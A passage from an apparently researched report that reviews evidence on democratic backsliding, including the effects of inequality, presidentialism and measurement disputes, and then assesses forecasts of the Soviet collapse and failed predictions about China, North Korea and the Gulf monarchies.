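Przeworski and Limongi's mechanism involves a destructive struggle for power, which describes a coup or civil war better than what happened in Hungary. A prime minister can fill the courts with allies and take control of the media without a fight that destroys factories. If rich democracies are protected because fighting is so destructive, they have less protection against their own elected leaders.

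Democracies now end more often through takeovers by elected leaders than through coups. Treisman classified breakdowns since 1972 on the Freedom House measure and found incumbents responsible for 76% and coups for 23%. He attributes the change to a steep fall in coups, not to an unusual number of incumbent takeovers. He also found that richer democracies were still less likely to fall in either way. In the Polity data, an income 2.7 times as high went with a 55% lower hazard of a coup and a 44% lower hazard of an incumbent takeover. Something other than the losses from fighting must explain the lower hazard of incumbent takeovers, and Treisman suggests that educated and well-connected citizens are harder to control.

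Wealth seems to offer less protection, however, against backsliding that stops short of breakdown. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied 23 periods of backsliding in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. They counted a country as backsliding only if checks on the government weakened both from courts and legislatures and from voters, journalists and civic groups. Income per head had only a weak and inconsistent association with backsliding, and the age of a democracy had none, even when they left out the United States.

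Inequality did predict backsliding. Rau and Stokes measured it with the Gini coefficient, which rises as incomes become less equal. The estimated chance that a country would be backsliding in a given year was 4% at Sweden's level of inequality, 8.4% at that of the United States and 31% at that of South Africa. Rau and Stokes suggest that inequality divides voters into hostile camps and convinces many of them that the system is already corrupt, so they tolerate attacks on it. The effect of inequality remained when the model included political polarisation.

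Washington Monthly's *Tyranny Is Downstream from the Economy* (2025), a review of Stokes's later book, quotes her saying that the association survived in a hundred different models. That rules out many ways the result could have come from the choice of method, but the tests were not independent, because the models used largely the same 23 episodes. Treisman found no significant link between inequality and breakdown, whether he measured income before or after tax.

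These results conflict less than they appear to, because Treisman counted democracies that ended and Rau and Stokes counted years of backsliding. In Rau and Stokes's data, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by the end of the period. Wealth and age may do little to stop an elected leader from attacking the courts but often prevent the attack from ending democracy. Rau and Stokes also left out democracies that fell to coups, many of which were poor and young, so their results may understate the effects of wealth and age.

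Definitions that focus on presidents and prime ministers can miss other cases. Sosa-Villagarcia, Incio and Arce argue in *The Rise of Legislative Authoritarianism* (2025) that legislators can also concentrate power, even when they belong to small, divided parties.

### Presidents or populists?

Linz's theory was about coups and deadlock, but his points about outsiders and fixed terms could apply to backsliding too. A blog post, *Economics and/or politics?* (2025), tested this by adding the form of government to Rau and Stokes's data.

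| Form of government | Years at risk | Episodes that began | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | 1,115 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Semi-presidential | 516 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Presidential | 488 | 14 | 2.9% |

Backsliding began about eight times as often in presidential systems as in parliamentary ones. After an adjustment for inequality, the odds were still about 3.5 times higher than in parliamentary systems when presidential systems were combined with semi-presidential ones, which, like France's, have both an elected president and a prime minister who answers to the legislature. Accounting for the system of government hardly changed the effect of inequality.

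Berlucchi and Kellam (2023) studied 1,358 terms of government in 98 countries between 1970 and 2020 and reached a different conclusion. For each term, they recorded the percentage by which V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell below its starting value. They then used matching, which compares each case with a similar one that lacks the feature under study. For example, they compared a populist's term with that of a non-populist who held the same kind of office and had similar support in the legislature. The matched countries also had similar populations, economic growth, trade and past experience of democracy.

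Populist leaders, who claim to represent a pure people against a corrupt elite, caused an estimated extra decline of 1.9% to almost 7%, depending on how the researchers identified populists. Having a president had no significant effect by itself, but populist presidents presided over larger declines than other leaders, including populist prime ministers. The evidence on governments with two-thirds majorities was mixed.

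The findings of the blog post and the matching study can differ even if both are correct, because the post counts rare, serious episodes while the study measures the average decline. About half of all terms had no decline. Suppose that a serious episode cuts the index by 30%, and that it happens in three of every hundred presidential terms but only one of every hundred parliamentary terms. Presidentialism would then triple the risk of a serious episode, but the average decline would differ by only 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss.

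The matching study also compares presidents with prime ministers who are equally populist. If presidential elections make it easier for populists to win office, as Linz's remarks about outsiders imply, this comparison leaves out part of presidentialism's harm. The blog post, by contrast, adjusts only for inequality, so some other feature of Latin America, where presidential systems are concentrated, may explain part of the gap. The record so far suggests that a presidential constitution is most dangerous when a populist wins the presidency, but it does not show how much the constitution contributes to that victory.

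### Has democracy declined at all?

Many of these findings rest on expert judgment, and in 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether that judgment was reliable. They collected indicators that require little judgment, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, how large the winners' margins are and how often leaders evade term limits. Most of these indicators had barely changed in a decade. Little and Meng suggested that gloomy news coverage might have made the experts stricter.

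Knutsen, Marquardt and their V-Dem colleagues rejected this in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They pointed out that V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions, on election violence for example, and do not rate democracy as a whole. A statistical model then reduces the influence of experts whose answers diverge from the rest. The researchers found no sign in several tests that the experts had become more pessimistic, but conceded that the model probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once.

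Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, said that much of the decline was in civil liberties, which election results do not capture. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried to settle the matter by building democracy scores from observable facts. It reported a tiny decline, well within the margin of error.

In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their response to the critics, Little and Meng accepted that their indicators might miss attacks on rights. But they asked why, if leaders had weakened those rights, those leaders were not staying in power longer. Voters may punish such leaders, as Little and Meng acknowledge, or a leader may weaken the courts years before the effect shows up in an election. Little and Meng also named Hungary and Venezuela as countries where backsliding was happening, so their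 argument casts more doubt on the size of the global trend than on the best-known cases.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether to count countries or people. Using V-Dem's classification, Treisman found that 19 autocracies became democracies between 2000 and 2020, while 15 democracies became autocracies. But the new autocracies included India and had almost two billion inhabitants, compared with 370 million in the new democracies. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* uses a population-weighted average to conclude that democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level. A theory about why countries backslide should be tested by counting countries, because India's constitution and income are one case regardless of its population.

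### The United States as a test

Linz had treated the United States as an exception because its undisciplined parties let presidents find votes among their opponents. Late in life, he told the journalist Dylan Matthews that his argument now applied to the United States, because the parties had changed and midterm elections cut each president's mandate in two (*Monday we celebrated our presidential democracy. Juan Linz thinks that's mistaken*). When Matthews asked whether American democracy would collapse into dictatorship, Linz said he did not know but thought the country still had enough political wisdom to avoid it. He added that in many other countries a crisis like the fight over the debt ceiling could easily lead to a coup.

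Linz was thinking mainly of deadlock between the president and Congress. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Carrier and Carothers (2025), instead describes a Congress that mostly acquiesced in 2025 as President Donald Trump took over some of its powers. Government auditors found three violations of the law that bars presidents from withholding money Congress has approved. Trump also dismissed seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside government departments. An outsider with a personal mandate and a fixed term fits Linz's account of how presidential democracies break down, but a compliant legislature does not.

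Carrier and Carothers compared the United States with Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. They judged that Trump had moved faster than most of the other leaders but had so far done less damage, partly because he had not changed institutions as deeply as several of them had.

V-Dem's 2026 report removed the United States from the category of liberal democracies for the first time in over 50 years. According to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), it remains an electoral democracy with free and fair elections. Particle News' *V-Dem 2026 report finds unprecedented US democratic decline under Trump* reports that the country's liberal democracy score fell by 24% in 2025. Berlucchi and Kellam recorded a fall of the same size in Hungary, but over Viktor Orbán's entire 2010 to 2014 term. V-Dem's score depends on expert judgment and is open to Little and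 Meng's objection, whereas the dismissals and the auditors' findings are matters of record.

American democracy has not broken down, so Treisman's main forecast stands. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of one of his talks from Stanford's Europe Center, also reports that he considered a decline in its quality "still quite plausible". But his models also covered the loss of liberal democracy, and he had described the American risk as extremely low on every measure. By V-Dem's ratings, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy within five years, and it was richer than any country that had lost that status before. One unlikely event doesn't prove that the estimated risk was too low, but it is a good reason to suspect that the models gave too much weight to a country's wealth and the age of its democracy.

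Inequality does not single out the United States either. Rau and Stokes estimated the country's risk of backsliding at 8.4%, slightly below the average for all the democracies they studied, which were backsliding in about 9% of the years observed. By their model, the United States was neither safe nor especially endangered. They built the model after the country's first period of backsliding and included that period among their cases. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that older, more historical theories would have pointed to the danger in the West, particularly in the United States, but concedes that few people had predicted it.

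## Who foresaw the end of the Soviet Union, and by what reasoning?

Theories about why democracies fail can draw on hundreds of cases, but the Soviet collapse is a single case. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985 and began to relax censorship and the Communist Party's control of politics. The communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power and failed within days, and by the end of December all fifteen Soviet republics had become independent states. Most Western specialists had expected nothing like this, but a few writers had, for very different reasons.

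### Four forecasts and many misses

| Forecaster | Date | Expected cause | Stated window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrei Amalrik, Soviet dissident | 1970 | War with China, added to discontent and nationalism | 1980–1985 |
| Emmanuel Todd, French demographer | 1976 | Economic and social decay | Ten to thirty years |
| Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, French historian | 1978 | Conflict between nationalities, made worse by unequal birth rates | No date |
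| Randall Collins, American sociologist | 1980 | Military overextension | Decades to centuries |

Amalrik's essay, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, described a regime too rigid to reform itself. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) summarises his argument that educated professionals wanted the rule of law, that workers and farmers were deeply discontented, and that any halt in the slow rise of living standards would cause explosions of anger. He expected a war with China to trigger the collapse. Living standards did stall, and nationalism did help to break up the union, but the war never came and the regime lasted six years beyond the period he had predicted. In 1984 officers of the KGB, the security police, laughed about the forecast with the imprisoned dissident Natan Sharansky, telling him that Amalrik was long dead while they were still very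 much present.

Todd relied on statistics, including foreign trade figures and a rise in infant mortality. He concluded that the Soviet economy was falling behind even its eastern European satellites, and that badly executed reforms would lead the non-Russian republics to secede. Of the four forecasts, his comes closest to what happened. The American demographer Murray Feshbach later used Soviet sources to document the same decay. Lipset and Bence note that infant mortality was rising while adults were dying younger, a combination that no other industrialised country had. But bad health statistics can't predict a breakup by themselves, since life expectancy in Russia fell much more steeply in the early 1990s and the new Russian state survived.

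Carrère d'Encausse was right that the strain would come from the republics, but she expected it mainly from the Muslim republics of Central Asia, where the population was growing quickly and had little share of power in Moscow. Riots broke out in Kazakhstan in 1986, but the Baltic republics, Georgia, Armenia and Ukraine did far more to break up the union, and the Central Asian republics were among the last to leave.

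Many earlier forecasts of Soviet collapse were wrong. In 1941 the US War Department advised President Roosevelt that Germany would conquer the Soviet Union within three months. In 1965 the French writer Michel Garder predicted that the regime would fall in 1970. Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor, rightly dismissed Garder's book as the latest in a long line of apocalyptic predictions.

Some forecasts with no good reasoning behind them also came close. Sun Myung Moon, the founder of the Unification Church, told followers in 1972 that communism would be in ruins in its seventieth year, 1987, which was a better date than Amalrik's. The political scientist J. David Singer published a scenario in 1986 in which the cold war ended abruptly in 1988. In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, Singer considers the year correct but admits that the events were very different.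 In his scenario, the United States launched a nuclear strike on East Germany, and the Soviets denounced it instead of retaliating.

### Collins's theory of empires

Collins's forecast offers the best test of a structural theory, because he derived it from general principles that he had published two years earlier. Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, a Polish comparison of two successful forecasts, lists five:

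1. Size and resources favour expansion. Big, rich states defeat small, poor ones and take their territory. Total population and total output matter here, not income per person.
2. Position favours expansion. A "marchland" state, which has few neighbours and natural barriers on its borders, has an advantage over an "interior" state with neighbours on many sides.
3. Interior states that face several enemies at once tend to fragment, as medieval Germany and Italy did.
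4. When marchland states confront interior ones, they absorb them or turn them into buffer states.
5. Overextension leads to disintegration. An empire falls when military control costs more than its economic and political resources can support. Ruling foreign peoples adds to the cost, because it inflames national hostility, lowers the army's morale and weakens the government's legitimacy at home.

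Collins used the advantages of size and position to explain Russia's rise. Moscow began as a small but fairly populous principality on the north-eastern edge of the Russian lands, with fewer dangerous neighbours than its rivals. It absorbed the other principalities between about 1390 and 1520, and Siberia then protected its eastern side. But expansion eventually destroyed the advantage of position. After the Second World War the Soviet Union was an interior state, facing NATO in the west, China in the south and the United States across the Bering Strait.

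The Soviet Union had also lost its advantage in resources. Collins counted 478 million people in the Soviet Union and its allies, against 493 million in NATO and 960 million in China. NATO's output was almost four times that of the Soviet bloc, and the bloc had 5.5 million troops to its opponents' 9.3 million. The Soviet Union also bore the cost of holding its empire together. Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's imperial overstretch* lists subsidies to eastern Europe, spending on Cuba and the war in Afghanistan, none of which paid for itself.

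From this Collins concluded that the Soviet Union would eventually break up into smaller countries. He expected the breakup to start only after a military defeat or a political crisis at the centre, and then to accelerate. He thought the country would split along the borders of its republics. Their own governments were powerless as long as Moscow controlled the army, the currency and the economic plan, but the republics kept national identities alive and could become real states as soon as the centre weakened.

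The union did split along the borders of the republics, but the order of events fits Collins's theory less well. Estonia declared itself sovereign in 1988 and Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, when Moscow still had its army and the party was still in power. Most of the other republics declared independence only after the failed coup of August 1991 had broken the central government, as Collins would have expected.

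The lack of a war is a bigger problem for the theory. Collins (1986) wrote in *The future decline of the Russian Empire* that changes in state boundaries almost always involve wars, including civil wars. The Soviet collapse involved fighting in the Caucasus, but no war between Moscow and either the departing republics or a foreign power. Military pressure from outside was also falling, since Gorbachev had restored normal relations with China in 1989 and was ending the rivalry with the United States. Collins could plausibly reply that Gorbachev made peace because the country could no longer afford the confrontation, but that would make the collapse depend on how one leader responded to the expense.

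Collins's forecast allowed a very wide range of dates. In the 1986 chapter he wrote that geopolitical patterns take at least fifty years, and sometimes several centuries, to have their effect. Lipset and Bence quote his view that extensive decline was very likely "before the 21st century", while Brzechczyn quotes him as expecting fragmentation to continue through the 21st and 22nd centuries. The actual breakup came eleven years after the forecast and took about three years, much less time than he had suggested. The forecast also still covers future events, so if Russia itself lost territory in 2090, a defender could count that as a further success. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Will Russia Survive Until 2084?* (2022), which adapts Amalrik's title, already suggests that Russia's borders could shrink to roughly those of the late sixteenth century.

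### Why most specialists missed it

Lipset and Bence borrow the sociologist Daniel Bell's distinction between changes that build up gradually and largely by themselves, such as the growth of cities or a slowdown in the economy, and decisions by rulers, such as declaring war or collectivising farms. Bell thought sociologists could chart slow social changes with some confidence but often failed to predict political decisions, which depend on "accident, folly and simple human cantankerousness". Lipset and Bence therefore don't blame anyone for failing to predict what Gorbachev would do, but they criticise most specialists for describing Soviet society in ways that ruled out what happened.

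Bell's distinction resembles the one between pressure and trigger, but it leaves more room for choice, because a ruler can also relieve the pressure or contain it for decades. If another leader could have held the union together by force until 2020, Gorbachev's decisions explain much of the collapse that forecasters have attributed to structural causes.

Politics and two academic models influenced the specialists' judgment. Conservatives thought the regime was too repressive to fall from within, while many on the left saw it as a flawed but improvable form of socialism. In the totalitarian model, dominant from the 1950s, every organisation answered to a single centre, which made it hard to imagine where change could come from. In the pluralist model, which largely replaced it in the 1970s, the government balanced the demands of competing interest groups, so the model's supporters saw little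 need for the system to change. Jerry Hough, a leading pluralist, wrote that any future evolution would very likely keep the existing framework.

Bad data also made the collapse harder to foresee. By the 1970s the conventional view, which the CIA shared, was that Soviet output was about 60% of America's, a figure that Lipset and Bence call untenable. Yet Feshbach's findings on Soviet health were publicly available.

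Even in 1987, experts with different views of Gorbachev agreed that he would not transform the system. Archie Brown, a British specialist, was hopeful about reform within it. William Odom, an American general and analyst of the Soviet Union, wrote that if Gorbachev did want fundamental change, his chances of controlling it were "virtually nil", and inferred that he must want something more modest. Odom was right that Gorbachev would be unlikely to control such change, but he assumed that no Soviet leader would take the risk.

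In 1969 the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski edited a volume of fourteen articles on the Soviet future, and six of the contributors treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. One of them, the historian Robert Conquest, warned that the political system was dangerously unsuited to the country's society and economy and that change might be "sudden and catastrophic". The profession was therefore more alert to the possibility of collapse than its reputation suggests, but these forecasts are hard to score because they gave no clear odds or end date.

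Brzezinski's later forecasts also varied. In 1976 he wrote that social change would take several generations to affect Soviet politics significantly. In 1989 he considered a complete collapse less likely than renewed stagnation, and gave communism slightly better than even odds of surviving in some form until 2017. Lipset and Bence rightly praise him for keeping the possibility of failure in view, but the outcomes he thought more likely in 1989 did not occur.

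*The CIA Vindicated*, in The National Interest, challenges the common belief that the agency failed to anticipate the Soviet collapse. But Robert Gates, then head of the CIA's analysts, told the Senate in March 1986 that he saw no hint of fundamental change and could not spare resources for "idly speculating" about a different Soviet Union. Analysts may have reported economic decline accurately without concluding that the state might disappear.

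Singer adds that careers depended on conformity, since governments and foundations rewarded people who shared the usual view of the Soviet Union as a permanent and powerful enemy. He felt social pressure too. In 1985 he declined an invitation to a Geneva conference on Russia after communism, partly because Moon's followers had sponsored it. When he later read the four volumes from the conference, he decided he owed the organisers an apology.

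### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran offers a different explanation, which would apply even if the specialists had been unbiased. His *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) begins with earlier surprises. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that the Shah could be overthrown.

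In Kuran's model people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. Each person chooses which side to support in public, and the choice depends on the rewards and punishments that follow and on the discomfort of lying. Let *S* be the share of people expected to side with the opposition, and let *x* be a person's private view, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

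F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)

F is the reward for siding with the opposition and f is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with the size of its side. N is the value of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. As *S* rises, the left side increases and the right side falls. Each person therefore has a threshold, the size of opposition at which joining it becomes worthwhile, and people who privately hate the government have lower thresholds.

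In a later paper on eastern Europe, Kuran illustrated this with ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0% protests regardless, but that makes the opposition only 10% of the group, which is not enough for anyone else to join. If a bad encounter with the police lowers one person's threshold from 20% to 10%, that person joins and the opposition reaches 20%. That is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20%, who brings it to 30%, and so on until nine people are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100% stays at home.

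The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46%, so even a perfect opinion survey might show almost no change on the eve of the revolution. A perfect survey is also impossible, because people who hide their views from the police will hide them from pollsters too. The protesters don't know how many others are ready to join.

Pressure still matters in this model. Suppose that years of shortages lower everyone's threshold to 20%, except for the person who already protests. The average is now 18%, which means far more discontent, yet there is still only one protester. In the original group, only two people could start an uprising if their threshold fell ten points, whereas in the angrier group any of nine could. If each person has a 1% chance of such a drop in any year, the chance of an uprising is about 2% a year in the original group and almost 9% in the angrier one. Over ten years, the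 risks are about 18% and 60%. A forecaster who could measure the pressure would be right to worry more about the angrier group, but still couldn't predict the year it would rise up.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, report a result that is somewhat more encouraging for structural forecasters. They simulated crowds of 100 people and let individuals occasionally act against their thresholds, for example by joining a protest slightly too early. This made the crowd more predictable. Impulsive people filled gaps between other people's thresholds where a protest would otherwise have stalled, so the outcome depended more on how strongly people wanted change and less on the exact mix of thresholds. The simulations didn't use data from real protests. The result also helps more with predicting whether an uprising will happen than when, because the timing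 of an impulse is still random.

Kuran's theory also raises a problem for anyone who tests structural theories on past revolutions. Once a government has fallen, people reveal grievances they had kept hidden, and historians can use these to build an explanation that fits almost any theory and makes the revolution look inevitable. Some of the new evidence will also be false, because people who had supported the old government now have a reason to claim they always hated it.

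The model fits the crowds of eastern Europe in 1989 better than it fits events in Moscow. Gorbachev's relaxation of censorship made speaking out less risky, which is the kind of change that would set off a cascade, but the model doesn't explain why he relaxed it. Party officials and the leaders of the republics, not crowds, made many of the decisions that ended the union.

### Can anyone predict such events?

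In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a debate on this question between Collins, Kuran and the sociologist Charles Tilly. Collins argued that prediction is possible with the right theory and accurate data, and offered his Soviet forecast as proof. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, replied that revolutions will keep surprising people because private opinions will remain hidden. The Arab uprisings of 2011 later surprised most observers. Tilly objected to the search for a single model of revolution. He argued that revolutions don't all follow the same course, so scholars should explain the separate links in each chain of events.

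Collins and Kuran disagreed less than it seems, because Collins claimed to foresee a breakup within a period of decades, while Kuran denied that anyone could foresee the moment. Hidden opinions also don't affect the quantities that Collins used. Foreign observers can count a country's neighbours and can at least estimate its population, output and armies. Kuran's argument weakens a forecast like Amalrik's more, because that forecast depends on how angry people are. Tilly's objection is more serious for Collins, because the breakup came about through a reforming party leader and a failed coup, and a theory of borders and armies doesn't explain either.

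Collins had dismissed the possibility of a popular revolution. Brzechczyn quotes him as writing that Soviet surveillance and indoctrination worked well and encouraged wide acceptance of the official ideology. Lipset and Bence, by contrast, credit him with seeing that people at every level had lost faith in that ideology. On Brzechczyn's reading, Collins predicted the outcome correctly but misjudged Soviet opinion.

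The Soviet breakup should raise confidence in Collins's theory, but only moderately. Suppose, as a rough reading of Collins, that the theory implied a breakup at some time in the century after 1980, with every year equally likely. The probability of a breakup by 1991 would then be 11%. Someone with no theory, who assumed that a great power has a 0.5% chance of breaking up in any year, would have put it at about 5%. On these assumptions, the breakup doubles the odds in favour of the theory, so a sceptic who began at one to ten would still be at only one to five. The support would be much stronger if the theory had predicted a narrower window around 1991. Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, a message to an email list of sociologists, accepted that Collins had predicted the collapse but thought it might be "a piece of luck".

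More forecasts from the same principles would help settle the matter. Collins's other well-known forecast is about capitalism and unemployment, so it can't test his theory of empires. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* also classifies it as a warning, not a prediction.

The other successful forecast in Brzechczyn's comparison is a further reason for caution, because it came from a theory in which geopolitics had only a secondary role. Around 1980, the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak predicted the end of Soviet-style socialism from the conflict between rulers and citizens. In his model, citizens revolt and lose, but the frightened rulers make concessions. Each new revolt involves more people and wins more, until the rulers have to compromise. This fits Poland well, where protests in 1956, 1970, 1976 and 1980 each led to concessions, including independent trade unions in 1980. Nowak was less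 successful in predicting what would follow. He expected a new kind of society in which citizens controlled the economy and culture, but Poland adopted ordinary capitalism.

Two theories correctly predicted the end of Soviet communism, though they disagree about its main cause. Choosing between them requires looking at the events that led to it, and these give mixed evidence. Mass revolt in Poland came years before Gorbachev, which favours Nowak, but reforms in the Soviet Union itself began in 1985 without any uprising large enough to force them, which favours Collins.

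## Which predicted collapses never came, and which collapses were missed?

People still cite Amalrik and Todd because the Soviet Union fell. If it had survived, their forecasts would be as obscure as Michel Garder's. Looking only at the forecasts people remember therefore makes collapse seem easier to predict than it is.

### The missing list

Failed forecasts are usually forgotten without being retracted. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, including Paul Ehrlich's 1968 warning of mass starvation in the 1970s. He thinks the public loses interest in such a prediction after twenty or thirty years. But he chose predictions that had failed, so his review can't show how often such predictions succeed. Likewise, the forecasts about China, North Korea, the Gulf monarchies and capitalism can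 show how such arguments go wrong but not how often.

To make a fair list, a researcher would have to choose the forecasts without looking at the outcomes. They could, for example, take every article on the future of a foreign government that three journals published in the 1990s, and record each article's definition of collapse, forecast period and stated odds. The list should include predictions of survival. It should also include governments that fell without any warning in those journals, because otherwise specialists could score well by writing only about easy cases.

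### China

Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in China for almost twenty years, made the best-known failed forecast in *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001). He argued that Mao's system could have lasted almost indefinitely behind closed borders but could not survive opening to the world economy. State-owned firms were losing money, the banks that lent to them were insolvent, and the government was borrowing heavily to keep the economy growing. Joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) would expose the firms to foreign competition, and the resulting layoffs would add to already large protests. A change of leaders due in 2002 would weaken the party just as these problems were at their worst, and some small incident would then set off the collapse.

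Outside the Beltway's *China's Coming Collapse?* quotes the book's time limit as "five years, perhaps ten", which put the deadline at 2011. China joined the WTO in December 2001, and growth sped up. Hu Jintao took over the party in 2002 as planned. The government moved the banks' bad loans to special state companies and in 2003 put $45 billion of its foreign reserves into two of the largest banks.

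Chang described the banks' weakness accurately and said that reform could still save the country, but he wrongly thought the party could no longer carry out even obvious reforms. He also wrote that China would have either a funded social security system or a new government. It has neither, and still pays most pensions out of current contributions and subsidies.

Some reviewers saw another gap at the time. In 2002 the Taiwanese sociologist Jieh-min Wu summed it up as "no alternative, no collapse". A review published alongside his, *A Coming Collapse or a Regime Effective in Managing Dissent?*, accepted Chang's account of the economy but not his conclusion. Chang had already answered this objection in *Chang's Reply*. He wrote that surely more than one of the party's 63.5 million members wanted to rule China, and that text messages could assemble a crowd quickly, as they had in the Philippines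 that year. He had also dismissed force as a short-term solution that would create new enemies. But ambitious members could also rise within the party, and the government learned to censor the networks that a crowd would need.

In about 2007, Chang defended the forecast again in *Will China Collapse?*, writing that he had not expected other countries to be so tolerant when China broke its WTO commitments. This defence is partly reasonable, because he identified a condition that did not hold. But he had subtitled one chapter "WTO Accession Will Trigger Collapse", and several of the other pressures he listed did not depend on trade rules. On 29 December 2011, two days before his deadline, he published "The Coming Collapse of China: 2012 Edition", in which he admitted the error and moved the collapse to the following year. Levine (2015), in *Is China Cracking Up?*, noted that Chang kept updating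 the timetable without altering the prediction.

The political scientist David Shambaugh was more cautious. Shambaugh (2015), in *The Coming Chinese Crackup*, wrote that the endgame of communist rule had begun, but said that nobody could predict when it would finish. He gave five signs:

- Rich people were leaving. In one survey of 393 millionaires and billionaires, 64% were emigrating or planning to.
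- Repression had intensified, which he took as a sign of insecurity.
- Even loyal officials were only pretending to believe the propaganda.
- Corruption was too deeply rooted for President Xi Jinping's campaign to remove.
- Economic reform had stalled.

Such lists can include signs that are always present and so can't show that collapse has come closer. For his third sign, Shambaugh described bored officials at party conferences and a stack of Xi's pamphlets that a bookshop was giving away. The historian Geremie Barmé replied, in a 2015 article reprinted in China Heritage's *Celebrating New Sinology*, that officials had been bored at every political conference he had attended in China in 42 years, and that the leader's works never sold. The same article quotes the economist Arthur Kroeber, who thought the forces that might push for political change were far weaker than the party.

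In *Q. and A.: David Shambaugh on the Risks to Chinese Communist Rule* (Buckley, 2015), Shambaugh said that the party could bring about its own end by repression and might also do so by opening up. He conceded that the security services were strong and effective. A year later, he told Browne in *Writing China* that by "endgame" he had meant a decline lasting years and perhaps decades. This explanation had some basis in the original essay, where he had called the party's demise "protracted". But he had also written that the endgame had progressed further than many people thought, and that claim is hard to test because almost any news is compatible with an endgame that can last for decades.

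His narrower claims are easier to check. He wrote that China would never become an innovative society without political relaxation, yet by 2024, under tighter political control than before, its firms were making most of the world's electric cars and batteries. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'China's Future' predicts the protracted decline of China's Communist Party*, his 2016 book set out four paths for the next decade, including one of hard authoritarianism and relative stagnation. The authoritarianism continued, and official growth slowed from about 7% a year to about 5%, so that path was partly right.

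The Chinese Communist Party is still in power in December 2026 and plans its next congress for late 2027. Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China's 2027 "Campaign" Season* (2026) reports that the party has removed four members of the Politburo, its second-highest body, in about a year. The article interprets the purges as a routine way of governing, whereas Shambaugh saw Xi's earlier purges as a risk to the regime. Forecasts of collapse continue, and Wong's *China Affairs Adviser Warns US to Prepare for CCP Collapse* (2026) reports one from September.

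The Diplomat's *The End of CCP Rule and the Collapse of China* (2015) suggested that China's communist regime was near its end because other communist regimes had lasted about 70 years at most. That limit came essentially from one case, the Soviet Union, where communists ruled for 74 years. Communists have now ruled China for 77 years and North Korea for 78.

### North Korea and the Gulf monarchies

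There was more reason to expect collapse in North Korea than in China. North Korea lost its Soviet subsidies around 1991 and its founder, Kim Il Sung, in 1994, and then suffered a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. In 1996 the commander of American forces in Korea told Congress that the question was how and when the country would disintegrate. Most experts on a panel the CIA convened in 1997 doubted that North Korea could last more than five years. The economist Nicholas Eberstadt also expected the state to fail, and published *The End of North Korea* in 1999.

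The Kim family still rules in late 2026. In 2004 Eberstadt argued that the state had probably come close to economic collapse in the late 1990s and that foreign aid had helped to save it. The forecasts had underestimated outside support. In 1997 another economist, Marcus Noland, also made a structural argument, but he correctly predicted that North Korea would muddle through. He reasoned that it needed only modest help and that its neighbours, especially China, feared the results of a collapse.

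Aid can't fully explain North Korea's survival, because the regime outlasted two sharp losses of outside support. South Korea cut its aid sharply after 2008, and North Korea closed its own border in 2020, which stopped most of its trade with China. Hungry people had no organisation through which to act, and the police punished whole families for one member's disloyalty. The government also tolerated private markets, which fed many people after state rations failed.

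In *After the Sheikhs* (2012), Christopher Davidson, a British scholar of the Middle East, predicted that most of the six Gulf monarchies, "at least in their present form", would be gone within two to five years. Their rulers gave citizens jobs, subsidies and freedom from tax in return for political obedience. Davidson argued that the rulers could not keep this up as populations grew and oil income came under strain, and that social media was making it easier to criticise them.

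The following years were an unusually good test of this mechanism. The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and no monarchy fell. The bargain that Davidson described was real, but the rulers could change its terms. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced a sales tax in 2018, and the Saudis tripled it in 2020, again without a revolt. The rulers had large savings, imprisoned their critics and helped one another. Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain during its 2011 uprising, and richer neighbours gave it a $10 billion rescue package in 2018.

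All six ruling families remain in power in late 2026, but Davidson's forecast was about the monarchies "in their present form". Mohammed bin Salman became Saudi crown prince in 2017, within Davidson's five years, and broke with the custom of sharing power among senior princes. If that counts as the end of the old form, the forecast was partly right about Saudi Arabia. Davidson's 2021 book, *From Sheikhs to Sultanism*, is on the much more personal rule of Mohammed bin Salman and of Mohammed bin Zayed in the Emirates. But the subtitle of his 2012 book was *The Coming Collapse of the Gulf Monarchies*, and few readers would have taken "collapse" to mean that a prince would gain more power.

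### The end of capitalism

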